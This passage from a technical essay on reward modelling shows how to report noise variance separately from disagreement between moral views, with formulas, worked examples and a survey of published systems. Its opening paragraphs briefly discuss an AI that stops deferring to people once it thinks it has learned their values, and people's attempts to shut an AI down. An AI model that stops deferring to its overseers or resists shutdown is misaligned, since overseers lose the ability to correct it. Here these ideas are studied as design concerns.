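One reply is that today's systems are far from having learned all they can. The LessWrong argument is about much more capable AI, but the gain from asking about the fable shows that a simple variance-based rule can stop deferring after a modest number of labels. That is a problem if the estimate has converged on the labellers' shared bias.

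Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point to a more lasting reason to defer. Even a robot that knew a person's values perfectly might not know something the person knows, such as that this friend hates fables. New users bring new facts, so no amount of training on old labels removes this reason, at least until the system can find out such facts for itself. The reason applies to reply A but not to reply B.

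A LessWrong page suggests looking for an AI that expects its own conclusions about value to be wrong even after taking all the evidence into account, including people's attempts to shut it down, but it gives no worked-out design. The page compares this to a puzzle in decision theory in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells a man that whichever of two cities he chooses will turn out to be the wrong one. An ordinary variance cannot express this kind of doubt, because it measures only the spread among possibilities the model already includes.

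## Building a reward model that reports the two separately

A reward model can report noise variance and moral variance separately if it keeps one score for each moral view and measures the noise in each score before combining them. Published systems contain most of the necessary parts, but none of those discussed here puts them together this way. The results for the bereavement letters below are therefore calculations rather than experimental findings.

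### The design, step by step

The designer starts with a list of moral views and a separate set of labels for each. The procedure then has five steps.

1. For each view, draw labellers at random from that view's group, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the group. Train a scoring output on their labels. Repeat with new draws to get, say, ten refits per view.
2. Put the views on a common scale by measuring every score from the same reference reply and fixing how much a point on one view is worth on another.
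3. For each reply, average the refits within each view and use their spread to estimate the error in that average.
4. Combine the views' averages, weighted by the designer's credences. The credences stay in a separate file that training never touches.
5. Report the mean, the noise variance and the moral variance for each reply. Then do the same for the difference between each pair of replies, subtracting one score from the other within each refit.

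Step 1 draws whole labellers because one person's labels share that person's habits. Suppose 20 labellers give 50 ratings each, and their tendencies to overrate or underrate fables have a variance of 1. These tendencies give the average rating an error variance of 1/20 = 0.05. Drawing individual ratings from the 1,000 as if they were independent would give an estimate of about 0.001 for this variance.

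Let μ_m be the estimated mean for view m, v_m its error variance, c_m the credence in the view and μ the weighted average of the means. By the law of total variance, the model reports

noise variance = Σ c_m v_m

moral variance = Σ c_m (μ_m − μ)² − leakage,

where leakage is the part of the spread between the views that comes from noise. For the fable (reply A), the letter that omits the fact (reply B) and the plain letter (reply C), accurate estimates would give these results:

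| Comparison | Welfare view | Honesty view | Mean | Noise variance | Moral variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minus C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 |
| B minus C | 2.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | about 0 | 4 |
| A minus B | −2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

An ordinary ensemble could give the top two rows the same mean and variance.

### Obtaining labels for one view

One way to get labels for a view is to group labellers by the answers they repeat. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) analysed a dataset that helps to show whether labels that differ from the majority's are slips. Four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from the other in 500 pairs and explained their answers. Two months later, they judged the labels and explanations, including their own, without being told whose they were.

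The odds that a label differed from the consensus were nine times as high on ambiguous items as on other items, partly because ambiguity was itself measured from the annotations. But the odds that annotators later rejected their own label were 0.68 times as high on ambiguous items as on others. Many of the labels that differed from the consensus were therefore stable readings of the sentences. Chew and colleagues also propose checking whether particular pairs of annotators keep endorsing each other's labels, which could reveal groups that judge in similar ways.

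Grouping assumes that the stable differences between people are moral, but they may come from taste or from how people read the instructions. It also requires developers to know who gave each label. Xu and colleagues report that HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset, at first included only average scores but now includes each annotator's individual scores.

Developers must use different answers to form the groups and to score the replies. Suppose a hundred labellers all value a letter at 5, and their ratings have a standard deviation of 2. Splitting the labellers by rating into a high half and a low half gives group averages of about 6.6 and 3.4, and a moral variance of 2.5, even though there is no moral dispute. Correcting for leakage would remove almost none of this variance, because the ratings within each half are close together. Developers can avoid the problem by forming the groups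 from ratings of one set of replies and estimating scores from ratings of another.

Developers can also write down the principles of each view and ask labellers to judge by them. This assumes that the text captures the view and that people can apply a view they may not hold. For example, labellers may be told that omitting an important fact is a fault, but not how serious a fault it is. If they all judge it too strictly, the refits will give similar but wrong scores. It would help to have people who hold the view check a sample of the labels for such errors.

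Developers can get labels most cheaply by asking a language model to judge as someone with a given view would. This assumes that the model can predict how such people judge. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) tested a related ability by asking a GPT-5.6 model to predict how 100 annotators had divided on each of 3,113 sentence pairs. Its average error was 0.46 on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible). Sampling error among the annotators would account for about 0.16. The model's stated confidence averaged 90 out of 100 and was almost unrelated to its accuracy.

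Asking the model again doesn't reveal such errors. Lail also had the model predict the rolls of loaded three-sided dice. When it had no description of a die, its average error was 0.53, but three paraphrases of the question produced probabilities that differed by only about 0.0002. A developer who treated repeated answers as refits would conclude there was almost no noise. Developers have to estimate the error in model-generated labels by comparing them with human labels. In the sentence task, Lail's fitted model gave each prediction about as much weight as five human labels. A developer could use such a figure to set v for model-generated labels, but would have to estimate it again for moral judgements.

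### Removing noise from the moral variance

Noise makes views appear to disagree. If two views assign a reply the same value but the model learns each view from separate labels, their estimated means will still differ by chance, and that difference is counted as part of the moral variance.

To find out how much it adds, write each estimated mean as the true mean plus an error e_m with variance v_m, and let ē be the credence-weighted average of the errors. If the errors are independent, the expected addition to the moral variance is

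Σ c_m E(e_m − ē)² = Σ c_m v_m − Σ c_m² v_m = Σ c_m (1 − c_m) v_m.

If two views agree exactly, and each has a credence of 0.5 and v = 4, this is 0.5 × 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 4 = 2. The fable would then have a false moral variance of 2 on top of its noise variance of 4, for a total of 6 instead of 4.

The correction is to subtract this sum. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) recommends an equivalent correction for measuring how much a model's performance varies between groups of people, and traces the formula to Cochran's 1954 work. Slides from a 2023 workshop, *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out*, add that uncorrected figures can't be compared fairly across different ways of grouping people. The same problem affects lists of moral views. If a designer replaces two views with five, all with equal credence, and divides the same total number of labels among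 them, each v rises from 4 to 10. The leakage rises from 2 to 5 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 10 = 8, even if all five views agree.

Subtracting the estimation noise can produce a negative variance, which researchers often replace with zero. When the two views agree and the errors are normally distributed, the corrected variance for a single reply is negative 68 per cent of the time. Replacing those negative values with zero leaves an average false moral variance of 0.97, nearly half of what the correction should remove. A designer who averages over many replies should therefore keep the negative values. For a single noisy reply, however, the corrected variance is unreliable, with a standard deviation of 2.8 in this example.

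Views may also share errors, for example if both use the same ratings of how comforting a letter is. The general formula subtracts the variance of the weighted average error from the average error variance:

leakage = Σ c_m v_m − Var(Σ c_m e_m).

If the fable's error is the same on both views, the leakage is 4 − 4 = 0, and subtracting 2 would be a mistake. Developers can estimate the shared part of the error by using the same draw of labellers for both views wherever the views share labels. They should also apply the correction to the raw estimates, because shrinking the estimates first removes some of the noise, and subtracting the full amount afterwards would correct for that noise twice.

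More refits on the same data do not reduce v to zero. Refits that differ only in their random start share all the chance features of the dataset, so averaging them removes only the noise from training. Refits on resampled data show how much those chance features matter, but their average still converges to the estimate the original labels imply. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves that the performance of a policy trained on n ensemble members approaches its limit at a rate of 1/√n, but any bias the members share remains.

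Suppose ten refits on resampled data have a variance of 4. The error variance of their average is then about 4 + 4/10 = 4.4. The 4 comes from the labels and can be reduced only by collecting new ones, while the 0.4 comes from using only ten refits. Treating the refits as independent measurements would give 4/10 = 0.4 instead of 4.4, and the correction would remove only 0.2 of the 2.2 points of leakage.

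### Checking that the two numbers mean what they should

Adding labels should reduce the noise variance, while the moral variance should stabilize. The table shows the expected pattern for two views with a credence of 0.5 each, assuming the noise variance is inversely proportional to the number of labels.

| Labels per view | Noise variance | Uncorrected moral variance, views agree | Uncorrected moral variance, views 4 points apart |
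|---|---|---|---|
| Original number | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 times as many | 1 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 16 times as many | 0.25 | 0.125 | 4.125 |

With the correction, the moral variance should average 0 when the views agree and 4 when they are 4 points apart, regardless of the number of labels. If it keeps falling as labels accumulate, it probably still includes some estimation noise.

Lail's dice experiment shows a similar pattern. As the number of observed rolls of each die rose from 0 to 10, the estimated uncertainty due to ignorance fell from 0.190 to 0.052. The estimate of the dice's own randomness stayed between 0.85 and 0.87, close to the true value of 0.892. This is good evidence that software can separate uncertainty that more data will remove from uncertainty that will remain, although the experiment did not test moral uncertainty.

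A moral variance estimate can be stable without reflecting moral disagreement. If the welfare-minded labellers overrate long letters by 2 points and the honesty-minded labellers don't, every long letter gets a lasting false moral variance of 1.

Another check is to plant moral views by generating labels from known scores, then test whether the model recovers those scores. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) did this for a model that explains choices by several hidden rankings. The model recovered the planted scores in most settings, but failed when there were many rankings with highly correlated scores, or when noise dominated. The first failure is a concern here because rival moral views probably agree about most replies. Separate labels for each view make the task easier because the model doesn't have to infer which labels belong to which view.

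Fitting each view by the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula can understate moral variance when the labels contain slips, as planted slips show. Suppose developers reverse a random 20 per cent of the labels that compare reply B with reply C. The share favouring B falls from 92 to 75 per cent among welfare-minded labels and rises from 18 to 31 per cent among honesty-minded ones. The fitted gaps shrink from 2.5 and −1.5 to 1.12 and −0.80, so the moral variance of the difference falls from 4 to 0.93. With enough labels, the noise variance would also be close to 0, and a seriously disputed letter would look almost uncontroversial.

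Developers can correct for this by including a slip rate f in the formula:

P(label favours i over j) = f + (1 − 2f) / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)).

They could estimate f from questions with checkable answers. With the right value of f, the fitted gaps return to 2.5 and −1.5.

Renaming or duplicating a view should leave the results unchanged. If a language model supplies the labels, its scores may change when "the welfare view" is renamed "View 1", which would show that the name affects them. To test duplication, a designer can list the honesty view twice, giving each copy the same labels and a credence of 0.25. The leakage is still 2, but the formula for independent errors gives 2.5 because the copies' errors are identical. The general formula passes this test. The rule that chooses a reply must also pass, which rules out giving each listed view one vote.

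### Systems with several outputs

The reward model by Lou and colleagues is structurally close to this design, since it has separate outputs for different qualities and an ensemble version. It scored 92.9 on RewardBench, compared with 92.5 for the reward model they started from and 92.0 for a version whose outputs had no spread. With a weaker starting model, it scored 89.9, compared with 84.4 for the starting model and 88.3 for the version without spread. We can learn little from these gains about the value of measuring uncertainty, because they come from the version in which the spread shrank almost to nothing.

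Qualities are not moral views. A letter can be comforting but evasive without raising any moral uncertainty, as long as the designer knows how much each quality matters. But a designer can build views out of qualities by giving each view its own weights. In the earlier example of a common unit based on comfort, two outputs are enough:

welfare value = comfort

honesty value = comfort − 4 × (1 if the letter misleads, otherwise 0).

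Errors about comfort affect both views equally, so they don't change the moral variance. The approach works only if the views value comfort in the same way.

*Pragma-VL* (2026) trains separate outputs for helpfulness and safety alongside a weighted overall score. The resulting model predicted preferences more accurately than one with a single output, so separate scores don't necessarily make a reward model worse. It learns how to weigh helpfulness against safety for each request, whereas the design above leaves that decision outside the network.

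Other systems learn from groups of people. *MiCRo* (2025) assumes that each label comes from one of several hidden groups, each with its own reward function. Developers choose the number of groups, and the groups' weights vary with the request. A group's weight estimates how likely a label is to come from that group, not how likely the group is to be right. The weights are the same for every reply to a request, so unlike the reply-specific credences of Szabo and Modgil, they can't overturn a ranking that all the groups share.

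*PrefMoE* (2026) sends different preferences to different specialised subnetworks. On simulated movement tasks, with the total number of labels held constant, its lead over a model with a single encoder was negligible with 10 annotators but wide with 100. A rival method that filters out corrupted labels got worse as the pool of annotators grew. These results support treating annotators' slips separately from lasting differences between them, but the subnetworks do not correspond to moral views that a designer could name and assign a credence.

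*Contextual Value Alignment via Multilayer Combinatorial Fusion* (2026) fine-tunes one agent for each value and then combines the agents over several rounds. It reports that the combined system performs better than single agents and earlier ways of combining them. The method aims to reduce conflict between the agents in the final answer, so a designer who wants to know the moral variance has to record the conflict before combining them.

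Some reward models learn a distribution of scores for each reply but do not distinguish the causes of its spread. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* describes a model that can give a reply a distribution with two peaks when annotators disagree, but the paper interprets the variance as a measure of the model's confidence. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses several annotations of each comparison to learn a mean and a standard deviation for each reply. Annotators' mistakes and differences in their values both contribute to that standard deviation.

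### Keeping outcomes and moral theories apart

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) keeps uncertainty about outcomes separate from uncertainty about moral theories for most of the calculation. Its planner checks, for every outcome a plan could have, whether someone looking back would have reason to regret the plan. Under a given theory, an outcome is regrettable if another plan could have led to a better outcome and also had better prospects in advance. A company that tries to develop a life-saving drug and fails has nothing to regret, because it took a reasonable risk.

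The planner adds up the probabilities of regrettable outcomes, counting each outcome once for every objection to it, and chooses the plan with the lowest total, which Kolker and colleagues call "non-acceptability". Theories have ranks instead of credences, and a higher-ranked theory can block objections from a lower-ranked one.

In their test case, Hal is a diabetic who has lost his insulin and may die before more arrives. He can wait, or steal some from his neighbour Carla, who may then die without it.

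| Theories and ranks | Hal's plan | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's wellbeing rank equally | Steal | 0.109 |
| Hal's wellbeing ranks first | Steal | 0 |
| Carla's wellbeing ranks first | Wait | 0 |
| Both rank equally with a ban on stealing | Steal | 0.237 |

The final total combines the two kinds of uncertainty. Kolker and colleagues attribute the 0.109 to the chance that Hal steals the insulin and dies anyway, which is a factual uncertainty. The rise to 0.237 comes from adding a moral theory. Someone who saw only the totals could not tell these causes apart, though the planner's list of objections would show them. The planner has no estimation noise because its designers supplied every probability and value.

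The planner would fail the duplication test under the published formula. Suppose plan X has a 0.3 chance of an outcome that is regrettable only under the welfare theory, and plan Y has a 0.4 chance of one that is regrettable only under the honesty theory, with one objection to each outcome. The planner chooses X because its total is lower. If the designer lists the welfare theory twice, the total for X doubles to 0.6 and the planner chooses Y.

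### The missing view and other objections

Critics can object that choosing the list of views is a moral decision. Kolker and colleagues leave that decision to the people who must approve a system before its release, such as its owners, regulators or those it affects. These people have a better claim to make the decision, but the list still isn't neutral. The best reply is that a reward model with a single output depends on the same kind of decision, which its developers make when they recruit labellers and write instructions. With an explicit list, other people can see which views it includes and recalculate the results with a different list.

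A more serious problem is that neither variance reveals a missing view. The refits measure noise only within the listed views, and the moral variance measures only how far those views differ. Suppose the designer has overlooked a view that forbids an AI system from taking any part in concealing a fact and values reply B at −5. If this view deserves a credence of 0.1 and the other two share the rest equally, B's mean should be 4 instead of 5, and its moral variance should be 12.6 instead of 4.

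In general, if a missing view deserves credence q and its value for a reply lies D points from the listed views' mean, the true moral variance is

(1 − q) × (listed moral variance) + q(1 − q)D².

A designer can use this formula to calculate how extreme a missing view would have to be to matter, but not whether such a view exists. A moral variance of 0 therefore means only that the listed views agree.

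If a labeller gives the same answers months apart and none of the listed moral views predicts them, the list may be missing a view. Developers can test this check by removing the honesty view from the list and seeing whether the check flags the honesty-minded labellers. It will not detect a view that no labeller holds, so developers also need criticism from outside the labelling pool.

The credences are hard to justify too, but many choices don't depend on their exact values. If c is the credence in the welfare view, reply B has a mean of 3 + 4c, while A stays at 5 and C at 4.5. When the designer ranks the letters by their means, the order is:

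| Credence in the welfare view | Order |
|---|---|
| Below 0.375 | A, C, B |
| From 0.375 to 0.5 | A, B, C |
| Above 0.5 | B, A, C |

A designer who is unsure whether c should be 0.6 or 0.8 can still rank B first. Ranking A over C needs no credences, because both views agree on it. If the order changes within the range of credences that seem reasonable, the designer knows which moral question needs more thought. Because the credences are kept outside the model, the designer can try different values without retraining.

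The last objection is how much computation this takes, since five views with ten refits each require 50 trained outputs. Developers can reduce the computation by making each output a small final layer on one shared language model. At the size that Banerjee and colleagues used, 50 layers would have about 100,000 parameters, compared with billions in the language model. *RewardUQ* found that methods with a frozen base model worked much better when the base had already been trained on preference data, in this case about 26 million pairs. But if those pairs taught the base to ignore a distinction that matters to one moral view, all the refits will miss it.

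Separating the two variances can save money on labels, which are likely to cost more than computing because each view needs its own. In a test on the 3,113 sentence pairs, Lail sent a tenth of them for more human labels and measured how much error this removed. Choosing the pairs with the highest estimated ignorance removed 15.0 units, compared with 8.2 for those with the highest total uncertainty and 8.3 for pairs chosen at random. The method Lail had planned as the main test removed 12.7 units, and its advantage over total uncertainty could have been chance. Choosing the pairs with the fewest existing labels removed 14.3, so a developer could get most of the benefit by counting the labels for each view.
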